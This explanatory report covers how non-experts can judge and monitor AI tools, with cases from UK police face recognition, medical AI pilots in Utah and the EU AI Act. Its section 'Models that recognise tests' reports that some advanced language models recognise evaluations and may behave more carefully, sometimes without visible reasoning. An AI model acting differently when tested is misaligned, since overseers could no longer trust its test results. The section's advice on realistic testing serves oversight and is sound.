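Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In the 1980s John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman was less pessimistic and listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

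A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but can see how two experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first knows more. He warns that coaching can also produce quick, polished answers, which is a danger with sales staff. The manager could send each company the other's criticisms and ask for written replies.

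Agreement from other experts counts only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose the manager thinks a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a hospital is three times as likely to recommend a good tool as a bad one. One recommendation raises the probability that the tool is good from 50% to 75%. A second hospital that ran its own separate test would raise it to 90%. A hospital that only repeats the first one's opinion adds nothing, and the probability stays at 75%. Goldman's condition for a second opinion to add support is:

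P(B recommends | A recommends, tool is good) > P(B recommends | A recommends, tool is bad)

Ten satisfied customers in a brochure may provide no more evidence than one if they all relied on the same test. The manager can ask each of them what they tested themselves. A customer who checked another hospital's test for flaws also provides some evidence, even without new data.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a certifier vouches that somebody has mastered what it considers fundamental. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the examination behind it. Even if a supplier has a certificate for its management procedures, the manager still doesn't know how many nodules the tool misses.

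Bias is often easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that the manager should always ask who paid for a test. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect, since the experts who could point it out may share it.

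Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place when it is due can see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, the manager can't tell whether a spot is cancer, but can read the biopsy reports later and count how often the radiologist was right. A radiologist with a good record can then help the manager assess other experts.

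A supplier's record is harder to check because missed nodules in the archive may never be found, and a new software version has no record yet. Track records are therefore more useful for choosing a radiologist or a tester than for choosing a tool. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical than Goldman about novices' chances of picking the right expert, but agrees with him that they have even less chance of settling the disputed question themselves.

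### Trust without understanding

Even the developers of an AI tool can't follow every step of its calculations. Computer simulations raise the same problem because they perform too many steps for any person to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results much more often than false ones. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory that Goldman illustrated with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning.

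Durán and Formanek also require reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, and describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation** compare the program with its mathematical model and its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis** checks whether differently built models give the same result. In one example, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, although one predicted 5% to 10% more infections.
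- **A history of successes and failures** shows how well similar methods have worked.
- **Expert knowledge** helps people choose assumptions and recognise implausible results. Durán and Formanek consider it a rather weak source on its own.

All four can support trust in an X-ray tool, but each must itself be checked. If the manager relies on a validation study, somebody has to show that its reference answers were good, and then that the method for checking them was too. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. In practice, the manager has to stop at some person or institution with a record that the clinic can check.

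Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that a tool is only part of the process that leads to a belief. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may feel certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. So the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. A supplier's test with experienced radiologists would not show how reliably a clinic's assistants interpret the same marks from the tool.

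Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability depends on what is at stake. A tool may be accurate enough to choose which images a radiologist reads first, but not to choose which images go unread. Neither the supplier nor a philosopher can set the required reliability for the clinic without knowing what happens after an error.

Third, they argue that non-experts usually need certifiers, because choosing a trustworthy individual expert is itself hard. Certifiers would need a list of the tool's main components, the problems its developers expect, and the precautions they have taken. So even if a tool has a good record, certifiers still need some information about how it works.

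Defenders of reliabilism also expect users to know something about their field. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) write that physicians should at least be able to judge whether a medical AI's output is reasonable and whether the input data are good, though they don't expect physicians to be programmers. The clinic's manager can't make these judgments, so the clinic would need access to a radiologist even if the tool had an excellent record.

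### Questions for a supplier's test report

The manager can examine much of a supplier's evidence without judging a single image:

| Question | Answer that should worry the manager |
|---|---|
| Who gave the reference answers? | Radiologists who had already seen the tool's marks |
| Which cases did the tester use? | Images from large hospitals with newer machines |
| At what threshold? | One chosen after seeing the results, or different ones for different figures |
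| Who paid, and who could stop publication? | The supplier, in both cases |
| What did the tester leave out? | Unreadable images, certain patients, or earlier tests |

Suppose a brochure reports a sensitivity of 94% on 1,200 images, half of them with a nodule, meaning that the tool found 564 of 600 nodules. The full report shows that the tester started with 1,350 images and removed 150 that the tool could not process, 75 of them with a nodule. If the clinic would archive unprocessed images, those 75 nodules count as misses, and the sensitivity falls to 564 out of 675, or 84%. The manager can calculate this from the counts, but a radiologist would have to judge whether the nodules were typical.

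Suppliers also have good reason to circulate favourable reports and keep quiet about others. The manager can ask the supplier for a list of every test of the current version, including any it stopped early. If the supplier refuses, the manager has weaker evidence than a competing supplier might provide, though the refusal doesn't prove that the tool is bad.

Even a full and honest report may not predict how well a tool will work at the operator's own site, as managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' hospital study found with all five of their tools.

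### How outside testing works

An outside tester can supply the testing knowledge that both the operator and the subject experts may lack. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, run in 2025 by the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Its organisers concluded that testers should begin with the risks of the particular use, and that suitable test data rarely exist in advance. An outside firm will therefore usually have to design a new test, and it needs the operator to explain what would count as a harmful error. The organisers also recommended checking intermediate steps as well as final answers, and using AI graders with caution.

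Other outside reviews look at how an organisation built and introduced a tool. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for such a review. The reviewer identifies who was responsible for each stage, from the original idea to monitoring, then interviews those people and collects data, code and documents. A table describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and the reviewer grades both the process and its results. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. One rating means that the reviewer did not get enough access to judge the system, which makes an operator less likely to mistake a limited review for a pass.

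The researchers tried the method on a private firm's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. The firm had not properly consulted the intended users of its tool, and one employee described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". An end user of the housing tool had no way to get concrete information about its effects. The researchers did not need a set of reference answers to find either problem.

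The pilots show that interviews can reveal poor planning, but not that the method can tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one, because the researchers did not collect the tools' data, performance results or documentation. The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance and related work, most of whom found the method sound. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review, and others brought up the cost of such a review. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. Goldman would tell a novice to note this interest, though it doesn't discredit the work.

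### The tests of police face recognition in the UK

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested several face recognition systems for the police. Its tests show that much can depend on a setting the operator controls. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports on NEC's NeoFace software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. In live face recognition, a camera films a crowd and the software compares each face with a watchlist, raising an alert if the similarity score reaches a threshold.

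The testers had volunteers walk through the crowd at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The testers knew who each volunteer was, so they didn't need experts to supply reference answers. They later replayed the video against watchlists that contained the volunteers' photographs and up to 178,000 other images.

At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, it raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. Even at that low rate, if 60,000 people walked past and ten of them were on the list, the police would get about nine correct alerts and ten false ones.

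The false alerts changed with the threshold when the testers used the watchlist of 178,000 images:

| Threshold | False alerts among the volunteers |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.62 | One person affected |
| 0.60 | Seven people affected, with no statistically significant difference between groups |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More people affected, and significantly more Black people than Asian or White people |

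Mansfield recommends a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible. But seven people are too few to show that the software treats all groups equally at 0.6, and the test could easily have missed a real difference. Even if three groups were the same size and equally likely to be affected, there would be about a 14% chance that five or more of the seven people belonged to the same group.

The police summary *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science and Technology in Policing, 2023) correctly states that the differences between groups are not statistically significant at some settings. But a reader has to open the full report to learn which settings these are and what happens below them.

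The same summary reports no variation between groups in retrospective searches, where police compare a photograph with a database after an incident. The software ranked the right person first every time, but the test measured only searches for people who were in the database. The software used no threshold for these searches and always returned its best matches, so a search for anyone else would have produced only wrong people. National Physical Laboratory (2026), a report on a different live system, makes clear that an accurate system must also return nobody when the person is not on the list.

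Police forces across the UK run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million images of people taken in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had the National Physical Laboratory (2025) test the software behind these searches, which is made by Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. It also says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results, but it gives no error rates.

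The journalist Tom Quinn reported from the laboratory's findings that, among searches that should have found nobody, the software returned a wrong match for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the analysts found these rates at a lower setting, so they don't describe every police search. At that setting, 1,000 such searches for each group would produce about 55 wrong matches for Black people and fewer than one for White people. A manager who read only the official summary could not have known that this difference was more than a hundredfold.

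Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, according to DESIblitz, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against the change because it produced fewer potential suspects. After the laboratory had measured the errors, the police decided how many to accept in return for more leads.

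The public learned of the results more than a year later. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its December 2025 *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the police had apparently deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. An independent test therefore protects people only if its results reach someone willing to act on them.

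The Home Office replied that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. These checks may catch many errors, but the laboratory's 2023 test did not include human operators, so it did not measure how many. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. In it, the Home Office promises to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence.

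The software version also mattered. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the supplier's later versions were considerably better. The poor result was for the version the police were using, and a good result for a newer version would not have made the old one safe.

### Tools that let non-specialists run tests

Easier-to-use testing software can also reduce dependence on outside experts. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe *VERA*, a dashboard for staff who approve language models at the French bank BNP Paribas. Engineers normally run the tests by typing commands. With VERA, a reviewer selects a model in a web browser, starts a set of public tests, and gets scores for properties such as toxicity and resistance to attacks.

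In the study, nine participants tried to launch a test run, and five succeeded at the first attempt. Two gave up within seconds, one ran out of time after five minutes, and one submitted the wrong page address. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is very wide, from about 21% to 86%. Nine of the ten people who completed the main part of the study were AI researchers, and the staff the bank built the dashboard for would probably find launching a run harder. Participants still rated launching a run alone as easy, averaging 4.11 out of 5, so an operator should watch people try such a tool instead of asking for their opinion of it.

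The dashboard did more to help people read results. The ten participants answered 42 of 60 factual questions correctly with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. They always used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. However, only three people could count the completed tests on the dashboard, which grouped the tests together, while seven could do so in the raw files.

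A simple display can also hide what a score means. The VERA dashboard combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, and four models scored between 58.9 and 67.0. About 35 of each model's points came from two scores that were the same for every model. The privacy score came from a scan of documents and didn't involve the model. The robustness score was a perfect 1.000 because the dashboard used a simpler substitute for the intended test. VERA marks such substitutes, a feature its developers added after a reviewer mistook one for a real measurement.

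VERA mainly runs public tests of general properties. A city official could use it to compare two models' toxicity scores and still not know whether either can translate a court notice into Spanish. To test that, someone would have to add letters and reference answers from the official's own work.

### Central tests and local checks

Small organisations can rarely afford a full test of their own. Suppose a good test of an X-ray tool costs €40,000, mostly for radiologists' time. One clinic could hardly justify this, but 50 clinics could split the cost and pay €800 each. A central tester can also collect enough rare cases and compare several tools on the same images. Few police forces could have organised a test with 178,000 comparison images alone.

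The difficulty is deciding who pays. If the supplier pays, the clinics save money, but a tester who wants more contracts has a reason to please the supplier. If the clinics pay, each may wait for the others to fund the test and then read the published results for free. Funding from a public body or an association with compulsory fees can avoid this problem. Whoever pays should agree before the test that the tester will publish the results, good or bad, including error rates at several thresholds.

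Central testing also spreads mistakes. If the reference answers are wrong or the images are too easy, all 50 clinics get the same misleading result. Conditions also differ between sites, as they did in the tests of the Epic sepsis model, so a manager can use a central test to decide which tools to consider, but not to find out how well the chosen one works with the clinic's old X-ray machine.

A small local check can reveal a large drop in performance, but it can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose a central test found a sensitivity of 90%, and the clinic obtains 20 of its own images with nodules that doctors found without the tool's help. The manager decides beforehand to stop using the tool and investigate if it misses the nodules in six or more images. The tool would miss that many about 1% of the time if its sensitivity at the clinic is really 90%, about 20% of the time if it is 80%, and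 about 87% of the time if it is 60%.

The clinic might find these 20 images by asking a nearby hospital which of its lung cancer patients had an earlier X-ray there. A radiologist would then have to confirm that the nodule was already visible, which takes far less time than reading thousands of random images. The clinic would still have to pay for that work, so the purchase budget should include it.

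## Testing a tool again after it is in use

A test result describes how one version of a tool worked with particular patients, equipment and staff. If the X-ray tool passes the clinic's check of 20 images, the result may be out of date a year later, even if nobody at the clinic has changed the software.

New patients can change the results while the tool stays the same. In the earlier example, about ten of the clinic's 1,000 monthly images showed a nodule, and the tool marked eight of them along with 24 harmless shadows. Suppose the clinic starts serving a retirement home and the number rises to 30 a month. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would mark 24 nodules and about 24 shadows. The radiologist would find a nodule in half the marked images instead of a quarter, which looks like an improvement, but the tool would miss six nodules a month instead of two.

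A new X-ray machine may produce images with a different contrast, and a test on images from the old machine can't show how the tool handles them. The way people use a tool changes too. The city official may have tested her translation tool on letters about parking fines, and a colleague may then start using it for eviction notices.

Suppliers can also change a tool without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers of language models disclose to the customers who build on them. All nine offered version numbers, but only five documented how a customer could stay on one fixed version. Eight published release notes, but fewer than half described how existing models' behaviour had changed. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. One model name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented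 releases in 19 months. The study covers only public information, so a large customer might get more through a contract.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how often such services change. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the researchers looked for lasting shifts in these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Nine were in the 14 services from the hosting company Fireworks, and none were in OpenAI's 19. None of the providers the researchers asked confirmed a change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

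### Methods of monitoring

Ordinary computer monitoring won't reveal most of these problems. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally fails to do so. The software reports no error and responds as fast as before, so monitoring that tracks only errors and response times shows nothing unusual.

An operator has several better methods, which need different amounts of subject knowledge:

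| Method | Subject knowledge needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of inputs and outputs | Little | New kinds of cases, sudden changes in the number of alerts | Errors that leave the counts unchanged |
| Known cases, rerun after each change | An expert once, to confirm the answers | Changes in the tool | Changes in patients, equipment or staff |
| Random samples sent to an expert | An expert regularly | Errors on current cases | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
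| Later outcomes | An expert to define and interpret them | Some errors that experts also overlooked | Recent errors, and cases with no known outcome |
| Incident reports | Little to file one, more to investigate it | Rare or unexpected failures | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

### Counting inputs and outputs

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates the question of whether the data have changed from the question of whether the tool has got worse. It writes a tool's performance at time t as:

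Mₜ = g(f, pₜ)

Here f is the model, pₜ is the mix of cases at time t, and g is a measure such as accuracy. Performance can fall because the mix of cases changes, even if the model stays the same. A computer can detect a change in the inputs by comparing this month's with last year's, but measuring performance also requires the correct answers.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 this detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The researchers then simulated the model's predictions with and without a correction for the shift. They warn that the same shift in a more important input could have affected the final score, which implies that this one made little difference. A shift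 in inputs is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool's answers got worse.

The clinic manager can do something similar with a spreadsheet. The tool normally marks about 32 of 1,000 images a month, and if only chance affected the number, it would fall between about 21 and 43 in 95% of months. But if the tool missed every nodule and still marked 24 shadows, the number would stay within this range.

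The manager should therefore also track how many marked images the radiologist confirms. If a quarter of the marks normally turn out to be nodules, 24 marks with no nodules would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 months. This second count would not reveal a problem like that of the worse tool in the first example, which marked fewer nodules and fewer shadows in the same proportion. But that tool would mark only about 20 images a month, so the first count would fall below the normal range in slightly more than half of months.

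Both counts can look normal while the right answers change. If doctors decide to follow up smaller nodules than before, the tool still receives the same kinds of images and marks the same ones, but some patients whose images it leaves unmarked now need a referral. Researchers call this concept drift. The manager will learn about the change only from someone who follows the medical guidelines.

### Rerunning known cases

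After an update, the manager can rerun a fixed set of images whose answers a radiologist has already confirmed. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much a system has changed between version t and the next one:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here x is a case and gₜ(x) is the kind of response that version t gives, such as marking an image or leaving it unmarked. D is the share of cases in which the response changes between versions. A change may be an improvement, so the comparison only identifies which cases to review.

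Suppose the set includes 40 images with a nodule, and the old version marked 36 of them. The new version misses eight of those 36 but finds one that the old version missed, so D is 9 out of 40, or about 23%. If the update had been equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The manager can work this out without looking at an image, and the result is a good reason to call the supplier. The set should also contain images without nodules, to reveal new false alarms.

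D doesn't measure changes within the same kind of response. If a city chatbot answers a question both before and after an update but now gives the wrong deadline, D is zero. *RADE* therefore pairs D with a check of whether the answers are correct. A small test set can also miss rare errors. If an update makes 1% of answers wrong, a set of 100 known cases will include none of those errors about 37% of the time.

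Chauvin and colleagues measured how sensitive such reruns can be. They altered five small language models in many ways, then tried to detect the changes by asking 100 algebra questions, ten times each. The questions reliably detected the removal of about a sixteenth of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while the hourly "x" check detected the removal of a thousandth. Running the questions hourly would cost about $332 a year, against 14 cents for the "x" check, but running them weekly would cost only about $2. But the "x" check needs probabilities that only 23% of the services on a large marketplace return, and it can't show whether the answers got better or worse. An operator with a programmer could use it to decide when to rerun known cases.

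Testing on old cases can't reveal a change in patients or equipment, so *RADE* adds a set of fresh cases to the fixed set. The clinic should add confirmed images from any new X-ray machine before relying on the tool to read that machine's images. It should not share the set with the supplier, who could tune the tool to those images.

The best time to rerun the tests is before an update takes effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new version until it meets set standards. This works only if the supplier lets customers delay updates, so the manager should ask about that before signing a contract.

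### Expert samples, outcomes and incident reports

An operator needs new right answers to measure how well the tool does on current cases. The official could send 20 random letters a month to a Spanish speaker and investigate whenever two or more contain a serious error. If 2% of letters normally have one, she would investigate needlessly in about 6% of months. If the rate rose to 20%, she would have a 93% chance of noticing within a month, but if it rose to 5%, she would have only a 26% chance.

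This method takes much longer to reveal a problem when the condition is rare. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 random unmarked images a month for the clinic, and the tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. The tool would then miss six nodules a month instead of two, among about 970 unmarked images. The chance that the sample includes at least one missed nodule would rise only from about 10% to 27%. The clinic will usually detect a faulty update sooner by testing the tool on known cases.

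Later outcomes can reveal nodules that both the tool and the radiologist overlooked. If privacy rules allow, the clinic could ask the nearby hospital about lung cancer patients every year instead of once. The information may arrive years after the error, when the supplier has replaced the software several times, so the clinic should record the version number with every result.

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and one report may be enough to stop a dangerous use. A small clinic may see a rare failure only once, so it also benefits from other organisations' reports. In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A useful report contains the input, the output, the software version, what staff did and what happened to the patient.

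A lack of incident reports proves little, for the same reasons as a lack of complaints. In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

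### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Outcomes can be a misleading measure of a tool's accuracy when people act on its warnings. Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses 20 others who develop it. The tool has caught 60 of 80 cases, a true sensitivity of 75%, and 60% of its alerts are correct.

Now suppose doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 45 of the 60 cases. The records show sepsis in only 15 of the 100 flagged patients, so 85 alerts look false. The apparent sensitivity is 15 out of 35, or 43%. The tool would have looked much better if the staff had ignored every alert, but 45 more patients would have developed sepsis.

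A manager who trusts these records might switch off a useful tool. If the supplier retrains the tool on the same records, the next version might treat the warning signs as harmless and warn less often.

Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so comparing flagged patients who were treated with those who were not doesn't solve the problem. A doctor can instead review a sample of alerts and judge whether the information available at the time justified each one. The hospital can also run a new version without showing its alerts to doctors, although they will still treat some patients on their own judgement. Withholding a random share of alerts would give the clearest answer, but it could be acceptable only where a missed alert does little harm, as with appointment reminders.

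The problem mainly affects tools that predict something people can prevent. When a tool instead marks nodules on an X-ray, a later operation doesn't change the image, so a radiologist can still check whether the marks were right.

### Utah's acne-prescription pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which human oversight decreases as evidence accumulates. An app from Nolla Health asks adults with mild to moderate acne about their health, analyses photographs of their face, and can prescribe a skin treatment without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance.

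ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a plan for an AI prescribing app in which two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, until it has served up to 500 patients. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app passed to a doctor. Each step requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

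Other accounts differ in the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it would end near the 600th.

Suppose that each patient gets one prescription, that the reviewers would recognise every serious error, and that they find none. By the rule of three, the highest error rate still compatible with each result would be:

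| Evidence | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% |
| 101st to 500th patient | 400 | 0.75% |
| Both stages, if the app did not change | 500 | 0.6% |
| One month of sampling, with 1,000 prescriptions issued | 100 | 3% |
| Nine such months, if the app did not change | 900 | 0.33% |

The first stage could therefore rule out an app that often makes serious errors, but not one that makes them in 2% of cases. That may be enough for a physician to stop approving each prescription for a skin cream, as long as someone still reviews every case soon afterwards, but it would not be enough for a drug that can kill.

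In the third stage, a monthly sample provides no more evidence than the first 100 patients did, although the app may be treating many more people by then. If five of 1,000 prescriptions contained a serious error, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it would not reveal a patient who stopped using the app after it mistook their rash for acne. The app's weekly check-ins may catch some of these patients, since those who don't improve go to a clinician.

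Chance also affects whether an app meets the 95% requirement. An app that agrees with physicians 90% of the time in the long run would reach 95% in a test of 100 patients about 6% of the time. An app with a long-run agreement of 96%, close to the figure Nolla Health reports from earlier cases, would fall short about a fifth of the time.

In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient, so requiring no serious adverse events is a weak test of the tool. The state would learn more from the number of prescriptions physicians rejected and the harm each could have done.

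Doctronic's renewal pilot shows how much the definition of agreement matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The system would meet a 95% requirement only by the second count. The second review could only raise the figure, as in any audit that rechecks only disputed answers.

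A fixed requirement may also be set higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the renewal system as often as with each other. An operator who sets such a requirement should first have two experts independently review some of the same cases to see how often they agree.

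The reviewers in the renewal pilot worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. For the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla Health to share patient data, without names, with outside auditors the state has vetted. Outside audits matter here because the company's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its app.

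Oversight can loosen later than planned. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Doctronic's plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. A plan should also let oversight tighten again. If Nolla Health replaced the model behind its app, the evidence from the first 500 patients would no longer apply, and returning to the first stage would be safest.

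### Models that recognise tests

Developers' system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, report that some advanced language models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual, so a good result may not hold in ordinary use. Researchers often notice when a model recognises a test because it mentions this in its written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, reports that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model might therefore recognise a test without leaving any sign of it.

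This matters most for AI agents that carry out long tasks, for example with access to a company's files or payments, and for chatbots that have to follow safety rules. It matters much less for the clinic's X-ray tool, which receives an image without any instructions or conversation that could reveal a test. A translation tool built on an advanced language model falls in between, but there is little obvious reason for it to translate a test letter differently.

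Operators of agents and chatbots should make test cases look like ordinary work. A perfectly typed request from a customer named "Test User" is easy to recognise as a test. The operator can use the normal interface and account, copy the style of real requests, and mix the test cases into a working day. Safeguards should prevent a test from triggering a real payment. An expert can then score a random sample of real cases by the same criteria. If the tool does clearly worse on the real cases, the operator should trust that result over the test result, whether the tool recognised the tests or the test cases were easier.

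## Legal duties to validate, and what organisations do

The law may allow the clinic manager to skip all of these tests and keep using the X-ray tool, depending on where the clinic is and what the tool does. The European Union's AI Act, a US exclusion for some medical software and the guidance for US banks divide the work of checking a tool differently between supplier, operator and expert. All three rely on competent human reviewers, but they differ on who must ensure that the reviewers are competent and whether the reviewers examine the tool itself or only its answers.

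### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone tools for certain sensitive uses, such as scoring loan applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the operator a "deployer".

Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk tools so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The supplier must enable these people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the tool's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the tool (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy of the text as amended in July 2026).

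The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the tool, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this clause. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Neither article defines how much competence is necessary.

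Suppose a clinic trains an assistant for a day on its X-ray software and allows her to stop using it if something looks wrong. She knows what the coloured marks mean and whom to call, but can't tell whether a marked spot is a nodule. She is competent if interpreting the output correctly means understanding the display, but if it means judging whether the mark is right, the clinic needs a radiologist. The Act therefore requires the operator to supply the missing knowledge but largely lets the operator decide how much is missing, and a manager without medical training is poorly placed to decide that.

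Neither article requires an operator to measure a tool's accuracy on its own cases. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the tool and, where it controls the input data, ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. But a clinic that never checks its unmarked images will rarely find such a reason.

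Operators must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. If the logs record which images the tool left unmarked, a radiologist can review a sample of those images. Six months is too short to check the tool against later diagnoses, so the clinic should keep the logs longer if privacy law allows.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as live face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people find the same faces hard to tell apart. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

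### Postponed and weakened duties

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks before that date. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new schedule covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. A credit-scoring tool would come under the earlier date and the X-ray tool probably under the later one.

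The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a more general duty on "AI literacy", which covers operators of all AI tools. Operators, who previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, now have to take measures to support staff in becoming so, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

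This is probably the only one of these duties that would cover the official's translation tool if she worked in an EU city, since translating letters is unlikely to count as high-risk. The city could probably comply by offering a course on the strengths and weaknesses of machine translation. The course might teach her to use back-translation, but she would still need a Spanish speaker to check the letters.

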